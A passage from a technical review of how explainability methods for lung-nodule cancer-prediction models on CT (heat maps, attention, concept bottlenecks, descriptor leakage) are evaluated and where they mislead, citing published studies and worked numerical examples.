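As α goes from 0 to 1, the image fades in from the baseline to the full scan. In the example, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 1 and the spike gets full credit. The attributions of all voxels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the software averages the gradient over a limited number of steps; *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) used 36.

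That paper also tried two baselines, an all-zero image and the mean pixel value, and kept whichever worked better on its training set. The choice matters for lung CT because the formula multiplies each average gradient by the voxel's distance from the baseline. Ali and colleagues scale CT density so that air (−1,000 Hounsfield units, the standard CT scale) becomes 0 and anything at or above 400 units becomes 1. A solid nodule at 40 units then has a value of 0.74, and emphysema at −950 units has a value of 0.04. With an all-zero baseline, a voxel of emphysema would get about a twentieth of the attribution of a solid voxel with the same average gradient, so the map would show the damaged lung only faintly even if the model relied on it.

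### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network passes the scan through layers of small filters. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that shows where its pattern occurs, and the grids usually get coarser from layer to layer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that uses the activation maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer. It first works out how strongly the score y responds to each one, by averaging the gradient over the grid's Z positions:

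αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂y/∂Aᵏ(p)

Then it adds up the weighted activation maps and sets negative totals to zero:

L(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ(p))

This takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Because negative totals are set to zero, the map doesn't show regions that lowered the score.

The drawback is low resolution. Ali and colleagues' network takes in a cube 64 mm wide with 1 mm voxels, and four layers each halve the grid's width, from 64 to 32, 16, 8 and then 4. The Grad-CAM map therefore has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 values, each for a cell 16 mm wide. An 8 mm nodule is half as wide as a cell and would fill less than 7% of its volume. The nodule also sits at the centre of the cube, where eight cells meet, so each of those cells contains an eighth of the nodule and a great deal of surrounding lung.

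The picture doesn't make this obvious, because the software stretches the 64 values over 262,144 voxels and blends them into a smooth glow that appears to follow the nodule. *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT* describes the same problem in heart scans, where the software enlarged Grad-CAM's 16 values 28-fold in each direction. The paper rules out any interpretation finer than one grid cell.

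Even a cell's boundaries overstate the heat map's precision. The layer sizes that Ali and colleagues give imply that each cell in the last grid draws on a region 93 voxels wide, which is wider than the cube itself. Tissue well outside a cell can therefore turn it red.

### Attention maps

Networks called transformers divide the scan into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, known as a token. An attention layer then combines the tokens, giving some more weight than others. For a query q, which represents what the network is currently working on, the weight of token j is

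aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

Here kⱼ is the "key", a list of numbers calculated from token j, and d is the length of that list. The layer outputs Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the "value", a second list calculated from the same token. An attention map colours each patch by its weight aⱼ, usually averaged over several queries or parallel copies of the layer.

Attention weights are easy to extract, but they don't reliably show how each patch affected the score. They always add up to 1, so some patches can stand out even if nothing in the image affects the result. They are never negative, so a high weight doesn't show whether a patch raised or lowered the score. The value vⱼ or any later layer can also cancel the effect of a large weight.

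An attention map of Ali and colleagues' network would cover only the part that adds least to its accuracy. The network uses attention only for a larger cube around the nodule, 96 mm wide and divided into 1,728 patches. On validation data, the full network had an AUROC of 0.952, and a version without the larger cube had 0.945.

Some variants of attention maps are meant to better reflect how much each region contributes to the score. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the score, and attention rollout combines the weights of successive layers. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, attention rollout and Grad-CAM gave more scattered maps than most other methods. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, notes that gradient and attention maps fail in different ways and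 treats agreement between them as more trustworthy than either alone. This is reasonable up to a point, but two methods can also agree because a nodule is the most conspicuous thing in the image.

### Where, but not what

If a heat map shows a bright ring around a nodule's edge, the model may be detecting spikes, which occur at the edge. It may also be measuring size, because the edge's position determines the diameter, or responding to the contrast between dense nodule and dark lung. Occlusion doesn't help to distinguish these explanations, because a block placed over the edge hides any spikes there, makes the nodule look smaller and changes the contrast at the same time.

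Ali and colleagues add lobulation, margin and texture to the list of things that a highlighted boundary could mean. Heat maps for heart tracings have the same problem. *Signal or noise?* points out that a highlighted T wave (the bump that ends each heartbeat on the tracing) could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the length of the interval before it.

If software prints "spiculated margin" next to a heat map, those words did not come from the map. Harrison.Rad can produce a separate map for a single word of its answer, such as "effusion" or "left". A similar map for "spiculated" would show which region led the system to write that word, but not whether the spikes raised a malignancy score.

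A highlighted region may contain no sign of disease. If a scanner makes everything slightly too bright, a model could correct for this by subtracting the brightness of normal lung from that of the nodule. The normal lung would then correctly get an attribution, because the model used it, but a radiologist might mistake the highlighted tissue for something suspicious. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists integrated gradients and Shapley values among the many methods that give attributions to suppressors.

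### What radiologists see in the highlighted regions

If a map doesn't show which features mattered, radiologists have to infer them, and Gandomkar and colleagues tested whether they infer the same ones. At a radiology congress in December 2019, they showed occlusion maps for 20 low-dose CT cases to 36 radiologists with an average of 11.5 years of experience. The AI had misclassified three of the ten benign cases and two of the ten malignant ones. For each case, the radiologists saw the slice where the map reached its highest value, drew boxes around the areas that mattered and described them in their usual reporting vocabulary. The researchers grouped the resulting 1,009 annotations into 41 regions, 17 on the benign cases and 24 on the malignant ones.

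The radiologists who annotated a region agreed on its main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only 5 of the 41 regions (12%). The areas with almost perfect agreement were vessels and a stretch of diaphragm or rib, which are normal anatomy. Agreement among all readers is a strict standard when there are dozens of them, and average agreement was higher. For benign cases, it was 72% when the AI had classified them correctly and 66% when it had not. For malignant cases, the rates were 70% and 50%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

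The researchers also looked for wording in the annotations that could have exposed the AI's errors. In the three false alarms, most readers called the highlighted spots nodules. Readers used "adenocarcinoma" (a common lung cancer), "satellite/spiculated", "lobulated" and "indeterminate" significantly more often than for the benign cases the AI had classified correctly, although each term appeared in fewer than a tenth of the annotations for any of the three regions. They also used "solid" and "circumscribed", which both suggest a benign nodule, more often than for the cancers the AI had caught. The descriptions of the false alarms therefore fell between those of benign nodules and those of cancers.

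Readers described the two cancers the AI missed in terms that did not differ significantly from those they used for the cancers it detected. They used "irregular/ill-defined" and "satellite/spiculated" more often for the missed cancers than for benign cases the AI classified correctly. Gandomkar and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that radiologists might overrule the AI when it misses a cancer. They suspect that the AI and its map may have led readers to choose suspicious terms for the false alarms.

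Both readings are hard to confirm. The radiologists knew the AI's decision, and nobody described the same cases without a map, so the study can't separate the map's influence from that of the nodule's appearance. Only five cases were AI errors. Showing a single slice probably caused some of the disagreement too, since a vessel in cross-section looks like a small round nodule until the reader scrolls to the next slice. The study also measured what radiologists wrote, not whether maps make them more accurate. Still, a coloured region alone seems unlikely to convey "lobulated" to a radiologist when readers often disagreed on whether the region was a nodule.

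### Randomising the model's weights

A basic check on any heat map is whether it depends on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones and made the maps again. One version randomised the layers cumulatively, and another randomised a single layer at a time. If the map stays the same, it cannot explain what the network learned. The paper also retrained the network on shuffled labels and checked whether the map changed.

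According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), these tests showed that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharp and attractive maps, were independent of the model's weights. Either method could therefore trace a nodule's outline clearly even if the network had learned nothing.

However, the test result can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a network with random weights. A CT crop with one nodule in the middle is closer to a single-object picture, so a poor result on such crops might be partly because there is nothing else to highlight.

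A heat map that changes when the network's weights are randomised is not necessarily reliable, because it may still not mark the regions that the score depends on. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* randomised three networks, saw the Grad-CAM maps change and concluded that the maps were reliable. Ali and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their nodule scorer. After they randomised the whole image encoder, the new maps had a rank correlation of −0.01 with the originals, and the top tenth of voxels had a Jaccard overlap of 0.066, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections. The maps clearly depended on the trained weights, but they then failed a test of whether they marked the regions that the score depended on.

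### Deleting and restoring regions

For a deletion curve, the software blanks or blurs regions in order from the highest value on the map to the lowest and records the score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly and leave a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so a faithful map should give a large area. Both areas need a baseline for comparison, and the simplest is the area from deleting or restoring regions in random order.

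Ali and colleagues ran both tests on Grad-CAM maps of 64 nodules from 50 patients. They divided each 64 mm cube into 512 blocks, blurred or restored them in 12 steps, and repeated the procedure with 10 random orders for each nodule. For deletion, the area was 0.834 with Grad-CAM's ranking and 0.828 with random order, so the ranking did no better than chance. For insertion, where higher is better, the area was 0.774 with Grad-CAM's ranking and 0.827 with random order (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.087 to −0.022), so restoring the regions ranked most important recovered less of the prediction than restoring regions at random.

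Details of the test may have made it harder for any map to do well. The researchers blurred only the smaller cube, so the nodule was still visible to the network in the 96 mm cube. They also ranked 512 blocks from only 64 underlying values. These points could explain why Grad-CAM did no better than chance on deletion, but they don't readily explain why it did worse on insertion. The test also covered only one network, which was trained to reproduce radiologists' opinions of malignancy. By that standard, 45 of the 64 nodules were benign, and there may be no particular region that makes a nodule look benign. Even so, this is a direct test of the most familiar kind of heat map on lung nodules, and such tests appear to be rare.

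Deletion and insertion have weaknesses of their own. A half-blurred nodule is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may move for reasons unrelated to the original prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* adds that this kind of test also gives credit to suppressor variables. And the two curves can favour different methods, as happened with kidney stones on CT in *StoneXAI-Net*:

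| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Map's peak near the stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.796 | 0.715 | 20% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.883 | 0.835 | 81% |
| Consensus of several maps | 0.786 | 0.971 | 85% |
| Random | 0.947 | 0.691 | 3% |

A developer who reported only deletion would choose Grad-CAM over integrated gradients, and one who reported only insertion would choose the reverse.

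### Overlap with marked lesions

Another common test compares the map with an expert's outline of the lesion. Some studies calculate the overlap between the outline and the brightest part of the map. Others use the "pointing game", which only checks whether the map's peak falls on the lesion or, as in the last column of the table, close to it.

*Frequency response compensation to optimize pretrained deep learning models* compares Grad-CAM maps with the nodule outlines in LIDC-IDRI and finds the strongest activation around the nodule in correctly classified cancers. *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* goes much further, concluding from maps of 15 test cases that its model's 98% accuracy comes from medically relevant features. Yet it concedes in the same passage that Grad-CAM is too coarse to tell benign nodules from malignant ones.

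Overlap with an expert's outline measures a heat map's plausibility, because the outline shows where the lesion is and contains no information about what the model did. A program that painted the same red glow in the middle of every nodule-centred crop, without running the model, would place its peak on practically every nodule. If a model based its score on emphysema several centimetres away, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the emphysema and score zero for overlap.

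A fair test therefore needs a comparison that accounts for the nodule's position. The cardiac CT study compared its Grad-CAM maps with random maps of the same coarseness and with a plain blob in the centre of the image. The blob would suit nodule crops well, since a map that can't beat it adds no information beyond the fact that the nodule is in the middle.

Researchers increasingly assess a heat map's faithfulness to the model separately from its plausibility to clinicians. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) assessed 13 kinds of heat map with 24 measures, including ten for faithfulness and six for plausibility. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammography, compares the map's overlap with the lesion to chance, then tests separately whether the map marks the pixels the classifier uses and whether the classifier relies on the lesion.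 If the results of those separate tests are good, overlap becomes more useful because it shows whether the map would lead a radiologist to the right place. Poor overlap is worth investigating whatever those tests show, since either the map or the model may be at fault.

### A theorem about attributions

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some of these methods can fail however carefully a developer applies them. The result covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score being explained and the baseline score. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to be "moderately rich", a condition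 that neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, using the attributions to infer how the model behaves can be no better than random guessing.

This can happen with a single input, such as the prominence of a nodule's spikes, measured from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the actual nodule. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 0.5. Model B's score rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 at the halfway point, then falls steadily to 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5 for both models. If the spikes were slightly shorter, at 0.9, model A's score would fall to 0.45 and model B's would rise to 0.56. The attribution is correct for both models, but a radiologist cannot tell from it whether shorter spikes would lower the score.

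The theorem describes what can go wrong across a whole class of models. It doesn't show that the attributions for any particular trained network are useless, and many networks may behave more like model A. It also doesn't affect the arithmetic for PanCan, because that equation has a known form that can't produce a curve like model B's. Occlusion, Grad-CAM and attention weights generally lack completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but that isn't evidence that they are reliable.

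Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that test it. Each value in an occlusion map is a small example of this. It correctly measures how the score changes when one block is replaced with air, but people go wrong when they use it to answer a different question.

### Do newer methods do better?

Some newer methods come with stronger guarantees. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) points out that Grad-CAM can highlight places the model did not use. The cause is that it averages the gradients over the whole grid before combining them with the activations. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position:

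H(p) = Σₖ [∂y/∂Aᵏ(p)] × Aᵏ(p)

For networks that end in a single fully connected layer (one weighted sum of all the activations), the paper proves that this map reflects the locations used in the calculation. These locations are cells of the last grid, so a map with 16 mm cells still cannot show which part of a cell was used.

HiResCAM would give the same pattern as Grad-CAM for Ali and colleagues' network. The network averages each activation map over all positions before its final layers, so the gradient is the same everywhere on the grid. The poor insertion result must have another cause, perhaps the coarse grid or the several layers that follow it, whose combined effect a single gradient only approximates.

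The kidney stone results favour combining maps. The consensus did best in all three columns of the table, although it beat Grad-CAM on deletion by only 0.01. A kidney stone is also a bright, compact object, and finding one is much easier than showing which aspect of a nodule's edge raised a score.

Retraining a model can also change its heat maps, and a better method may not prevent this. In *Signal or noise?*, models trained on the same data with different random starting points all performed well, but their heat maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Each map might be faithful to its own model, yet a hospital could still see the highlighted regions move after a software update that left accuracy unchanged. Similarly, refitting PanCan nearly doubled the coefficient for spiculation without improving the model's ranking of nodules.

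*Auditing Sybil* (2026) modifies occlusion by replacing whole nodules with generated lung tissue, so the model receives a realistic scan instead of one with a blank cube in it.

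## Models that rate nodule shape and texture before predicting cancer

Heat maps show which part of a scan affected a score, but not what is there. Some developers therefore use the descriptor ratings in LIDC-IDRI to train a model to rate the nodule in radiologists' terms, and display the model's ratings beside the malignancy score. A radiologist who reads "spiculation 4 out of 5, malignancy 80%" will probably assume that the spiculation rating contributed to the 80%, but whether it did depends on how the developers connected the two outputs.

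### Two ways to connect descriptors and score

In a side-by-side model, a network turns the scan into a list of image features h. Separate branches then compute the descriptors ĉ and the malignancy score ŷ from those features:

ĉ = g(h) and ŷ = f(h)

The model outputs the ratings ĉ alongside the cancer score, but the formula for the score doesn't contain them. Changing a nodule's spiculation rating from 4 to 1 therefore doesn't change its score. The ratings can still matter during training, because both branches share h, and learning to rate spiculation may lead the network to learn features that also help it recognise cancer.

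A concept bottleneck computes the score only from the predicted descriptors:

ĉ = g(h) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

If a model computes its cancer score only from the predicted descriptors, two nodules with the same descriptors must get the same score. Many published models instead use ŷ = f(h, ĉ), where h is the image features and ĉ is the predicted descriptors, so the score can depend on either or both. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls the direct route from image features to score a bypass.

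Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 617 solid nodules with diagnoses confirmed by surgery, then added a side-by-side branch that learned six ratings from LIDC-IDRI. The AUROC rose from 0.763 to 0.773, and accuracy stayed at 67.3%. *A Synthesizing Semantic Characteristics Lung Nodules Classification Method* also treats descriptor prediction as an auxiliary task, meant to make the malignancy prediction more accurate. This is a sensible use of the ratings, but they still don't explain the malignancy score.

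### What earlier nodule models used for the score

The hierarchical semantic convolutional neural network (HSCNN) is an early example of the mixed design. Shen, Han and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, gave it branches that rate margin, texture, sphericity, subtlety and calcification. They left out spiculation and lobulation because their ratings in LIDC-IDRI are inconsistent. The part of the network that predicts malignancy uses the shared image features and an intermediate layer from each branch, but not the final ratings. A radiologist therefore can't change a rating such as "poorly defined margin" to see how the malignancy score changes.

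The descriptor branches raised HSCNN's AUROC from 0.847 to 0.856. Some of the ratings were poor, though, with an AUROC of 0.57 for telling rounder nodules from less round ones. In one published example, the network got four of the five descriptors wrong but correctly classified the nodule as benign. In another, it got all five right but classified a benign nodule as malignant. A bottleneck model could produce both results too, but a radiologist could trace them to particular descriptors. With HSCNN's design, a radiologist can't tell whether the descriptors affected either result.

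*Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019) presents X-Caps, a model that removes the direct route from the image features to the malignancy prediction. X-Caps has six capsules, groups of neurons that each output a vector of 16 numbers. The length of each vector gives the rating for one descriptor, and the malignancy prediction uses only the six vectors. LaLonde and colleagues conclude that the prediction comes solely from features a radiologist can interpret.

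The prediction uses all 96 numbers in the six vectors, but the radiologist sees only the vectors' lengths. Vectors of the same length can point in different directions, so two nodules with identical ratings can get different scores. Training also encourages the vectors to carry extra information, because the network has to reconstruct the nodule's image from them. When LaLonde and colleagues removed the reconstruction task, malignancy accuracy fell from 86.4% to 80.3%. They regard the task as regularisation, a constraint that stops a network from memorising its training cases, but extra detail about the nodule's size and appearance may also have helped.

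*Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2023) describes Proto-Caps, which keeps the 16-number capsules and has eight of them, one for each descriptor. It adds prototypes, training nodules that stand for particular ratings. For a new nodule, the software finds the closest spiculation prototype and shows its picture and rating, so a radiologist can compare the two nodules. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée et al., 2024) later examined these explanations with readers. The score, however, comes from the capsule vectors, not the prototype's rating.

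High accuracy is little evidence that a model uses the descriptors. In one of the 2023 experiments, Proto-Caps classified malignancy with 93.0% accuracy when trained with descriptor ratings for all nodules, and 92.4% when trained with none. Without the ratings, its capsules don't correspond to anything a radiologist could name. Gallée and colleagues also report a strong relationship between correct descriptors and correct malignancy predictions, based on a logistic regression with an accuracy of 0.93. If the regression predicted whether the malignancy result was correct, that figure is unimpressive, because always answering "correct" would be right 93% of the time.

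MERA, a more recent model, predicts malignancy from both image features and predicted descriptors, so image information can bypass the descriptors. In *MERA*, Lu, Yin and colleagues (2025) first trained a transformer on unlabeled nodule images, then trained a separate linear layer for each descriptor and another for malignancy. They describe the descriptors as informing the final prediction.

The equations they give allow a stronger conclusion than that the score can avoid the descriptors. The descriptors are linear functions of the image features, z = Af, leaving out constants. The malignancy score is a weighted sum of both:

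u·f + w·z = (u + Aᵀw)·f

A model with image weights u + Aᵀw and a weight of zero on every descriptor would therefore give each nodule the same score as the original model. The descriptors add no information the malignancy layer didn't already have, and the division of weight between image inputs and descriptors is arbitrary. A statement such as "spiculation contributed 0.4" would depend on how the weight happened to be divided during training.

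MERA's accuracy was 93% for spiculation and above 90% for the other six descriptors, even when Lu and colleagues used only 1% of the annotations, but their measure of accuracy is generous. They count a rating as correct if it is within one point of the radiologists' rating on a five-point scale, as do the X-Caps and Proto-Caps papers. A program that rated every nodule's spiculation as 2 would be correct for all nodules that radiologists rated 1, 2 or 3, probably most of them. In another test, Lu and colleagues gave each nodule the most common rating among its 250 most similar training images, and this crude method reached 92% for spiculation.

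### An additive model of the descriptors

Dumaev, Molodyakov and Utkin (2024), in *Concept-based Explainable Malignancy Scoring on Pulmonary Nodules in CT Images*, built a model in which the score does pass through the descriptors. A convolutional network predicts six numerical ratings and two categories, calcification and internal structure. The score is then

ŷ = β + Σⱼ sⱼ(ĉⱼ)

where β is a constant and sⱼ is a curve that small subnetworks learn for descriptor j. This is the same structure as the PanCan equation, with curves in place of most of the straight lines. Spiculation's contribution is the height of its curve at the predicted rating, and it doesn't depend on the other descriptors.

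The model has one curve per descriptor, so a radiologist can inspect all of it. More spiculation raises the score, more solid texture lowers it, and the absence of calcification adds to it. Dumaev and colleagues note that all three patterns agree with clinical experience. This agreement is less surprising because the model learned to predict radiologists' suspicion of cancer, not confirmed diagnoses.

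They measured descriptor errors on a scale from 0 to 1. With their best network, the average error was 0.115 for spiculation and 0.125 for lobulation, or about half a point on the original five-point scale. Errors on individual nodules can be larger. In one of their examples, the model rated lobulation at 0.47, while the radiologists' average was 0.12, roughly the difference between 3 and 1.5 out of 5. Yet its malignancy score of 0.76 almost matched the radiologists' 0.75. The printed contribution for lobulation would correctly describe the calculation, but it would refer to bulges that the radiologists mostly didn't see.

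### Descriptors from frozen CT encoders

The nodule bottleneck that Tushar and colleagues published in 2026 shows this problem more clearly because they tested it on screening nodules with cancer diagnoses. They started with two foundation models, large networks that other developers had trained on CT scans for general use. CT-FM learned from whole CT scans and turns a cube of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels around the nodule into 512 numbers. FMCIB learned from nodules and other lesions and turns a 50 mm cube into 4,096 numbers. Tushar and colleagues did not train either model further.

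For each encoder, they fitted eight ridge regressions, one per LIDC-IDRI descriptor, to the median ratings of 2,610 nodules. Ridge regression predicts a rating as b + w·h, a constant plus a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers, and chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (cᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error over all nodules. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a regression with 4,096 weights could fit all 2,610 ratings perfectly and still fail to predict ratings for new nodules.

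An additive classifier then predicts cancer from the eight predicted descriptors and the nodule's size. Tushar and colleagues trained it on 5,302 LUNA25 nodules and tested it on 581 other nodules from the same collection, then on the whole Duke dataset. The image can affect the score only through these nine inputs, so they form a bottleneck.

They measured concept fidelity, the agreement between predicted descriptors and radiologists' ratings, with R²:

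R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the average rating. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than giving every nodule the average rating. The table shows cross-validated values, computed on nodules not used to fit the regression. It also shows how much the average predicted cancer risk rises when the descriptor moves from its 10th to its 90th percentile with the other inputs fixed.

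| Descriptor | R², CT-FM | R², FMCIB | Rise in risk, CT-FM | Rise in risk, FMCIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculation | 0.08 | 0.17 | 3 points | 3 points |
| Lobulation | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4 points | 7 points |
| Subtlety | 0.11 | 0.24 | 2 points | 5 points |

These R² values are low. With an R² of 0.17, the typical (root-mean-square) error in predicted spiculation is only 9% smaller than if the software had given every nodule the average rating, and with 0.08 it is 4% smaller. The R² values for texture were about the same (0.07 and 0.17), and those for calcification, sphericity and internal structure were close to zero. Disagreement among the LIDC-IDRI readers limits how high any model could score, but it can't explain why FMCIB scored twice as high as CT-FM on the same ratings.

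FMCIB's R² was 0.98 on the nodules used for fitting. A developer who reported only that figure would appear to have solved the problem.

The contributions in this model are exact. If the printout lists a contribution of 0.3 to the log-odds for spiculation, the classifier added 0.3 for its spiculation input. But that input only loosely matches what radiologists mean by spiculation, so "spiculation" may be a poor label for it, even though the explanation accurately describes how the classifier calculates its prediction from the nine inputs.

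Lobulation has the largest effect on risk with both encoders, even though CT-FM's version accounts for only 5% of the variation in radiologists' ratings. The clinical evidence linking lobulation to cancer is also weaker than for spiculation, and the PanCan equation doesn't include lobulation. Its large effect may arise because the input labelled "lobulation" also contains information about something else, such as the nodule's bulk or the tissue around it, but the study doesn't test this.

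### When a descriptor carries other information

The general name for this problem is leakage, which occurs when a predicted descriptor contains information about cancer that the true descriptor does not, and the classifier uses it. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy and is supposed to use only concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training may lead the network to encode signs of spread in the number labelled "grade".

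A small invented example shows how this works with nodules. Suppose that 100 of 200 nodules are spiculated, and that half of each group lie next to emphysema. The model's predicted spiculation depends on both facts:

| True spiculation | Emphysema nearby | Predicted spiculation | Nodules | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Yes | No | 0.7 | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 50 | 15 (30%) |
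| No | No | 0.1 | 50 | 5 (10%) |

If values of 0.5 or more count as spiculated, the model would score 100% on a test of descriptor accuracy. But a classifier that uses the exact values can separate nodules with an 80% risk from those with a 40% risk, even when all of them are equally spiculated. The printout would attribute the difference to spiculation, although it comes entirely from emphysema.

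*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about whether a nodule is cancer, in bits. For a group in which a share p has cancer, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Knowing only the true spiculation c gives risks of 60% and 20% and an average entropy of 0.846 bits. Also knowing the predicted value ĉ gives the four risks in the table and lowers the average to 0.761 bits. The leakage is the difference, 0.086 bits before rounding the two averages. Knowing the true spiculation reduces the initial uncertainty by 0.125 bits, so the leakage is about two-thirds of the information that the true spiculation provides.

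Leakage also makes the model more accurate, which is why training tends to produce it. In the example, the predicted values rank the nodules with an AUROC of 0.79. If the developer rounds these values to 0 or 1 before they reach the classifier, the emphysema information is lost and the AUROC drops to 0.71. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a model that rounds its concepts this way a hard concept bottleneck. According to Parisini and colleagues, a hard bottleneck has no leakage if its developers also train the concept predictor and the classifier separately on true labels.

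The risk of leakage is greater in joint training, which also adjusts the descriptor predictions to reduce errors in the final cancer score. Dumaev and colleagues trained their model this way. Tushar and colleagues fitted the descriptors first and never adjusted them to predict cancer, which removes one cause of leakage. But their classifier still learned to predict cancer from unrounded descriptor values calculated from hundreds or thousands of image features.

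Parisini and colleagues propose two scores for measuring leakage in a trained model. The concepts-task score compares how much information the predicted and the true concepts carry about the outcome. In the invented example, this would be 0.210 bits for the predicted concepts and 0.125 bits for the true ones, before any rescaling. The interconcept score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts, for example to check whether predicted spiculation also carries information about lobulation. In their experiments, the two scores strongly predicted how models behaved when someone corrected a concept. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another measure based on information theory and test it mainly on synthetic data.

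A model can have a low leakage score without relying on its descriptors. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the concepts-task score for four designs, using one training run of each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector somewhat as X-Caps does, scored 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts contained hardly any extra information because its predictions did not use them. A side-by-side nodule model could get a near-perfect score for the same reason.

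These measures are hard to apply to lung nodules because they require true descriptors and true outcomes for the same cases. LIDC-IDRI has descriptor ratings but few confirmed diagnoses, while LUNA25 has diagnoses but no ratings. Tushar and colleagues don't report a leakage score. To calculate one, radiologists would have to rate nodules with known outcomes, preferably with several radiologists rating each nodule.

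### Correcting a descriptor

The main practical advantage of a bottleneck is that a radiologist who disagrees with a descriptor can replace it and recompute the score. Suppose an additive model gives a nodule a 10% risk, or −2.2 in log-odds, and +0.5 of that comes from a high spiculation rating. The radiologist sees a smooth edge and changes the rating to "none", which contributes −0.2. The total falls by 0.7 to −2.9, and the risk falls to 5%. The model doesn't need retraining, and the other contributions stay the same. In a side-by-side model, the same correction would change the printed descriptor but not the risk score.

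Leakage can make a correction misleading. In the invented example, the model might mistake a smooth nodule beside emphysema for a spiculated one and predict a spiculation score of 0.9, which means a risk of 80%. If the radiologist changes the score to the lowest value, 0.1, the risk falls to 10%, but the true risk for smooth nodules beside emphysema is 30%. The correction removes the accurate information about emphysema along with the error about spiculation, because both were in the same number.

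The scale of the inputs can cause errors even without leakage. When a regression has an R² of 0.17, its predictions stay close to the average and typically vary only about 40% as much as the ratings they are meant to match (the square root of 0.17 is 0.41). The classifier was trained on these compressed values, so if a radiologist enters a true 5 out of 5, the number may be far outside the range of the classifier's training data, and the recomputed score may overstate the effect. A developer could reduce this problem by first converting the radiologist's rating to the scale of the predictions.

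Tushar and colleagues showed that editing a descriptor changes the risk their model predicts, but they made the edits automatically. Neither they nor Dumaev and colleagues tested whether the scores became more accurate after radiologists corrected the descriptors. On average, moving spiculation across most of its predicted range changed the risk by only three percentage points, so many corrections would probably not change the next step in a patient's care.

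### Does a bottleneck cost accuracy?

LaLonde and colleagues argue that explainable models need not be much less accurate than others. X-Caps reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the best conventional network in their comparison. MERA reached 87.6%, compared with 88.1% for a conventional network that Lu and colleagues trained from end to end. Both differences are small, but neither model has to predict cancer from its nodule ratings alone. X-Caps can pass extra information through its vectors, and MERA can use the image features directly.

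The LIDC-IDRI labels also favour models that use descriptors, because the same radiologists rated both the descriptors and the likelihood of malignancy. Their descriptor ratings should therefore predict their malignancy ratings better than they predict cancer. The X-Caps, Proto-Caps and MERA papers leave out nodules with a malignancy rating of 3 ("indeterminate"), which removes many of the cases where a radiologist would most want help.

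Tushar and colleagues avoided both problems by using screening nodules with cancer diagnoses. On the Duke nodules, their results were as follows:

| Inputs to the model | AUROC (95% confidence interval where reported) |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 0.73 |
| Descriptors from FMCIB, plus size | 0.73 (0.70–0.76) |
| Descriptors from CT-FM, plus size | 0.72 (0.68–0.75) |
| All image features from FMCIB | 0.67 |
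| All image features from CT-FM | 0.60 |

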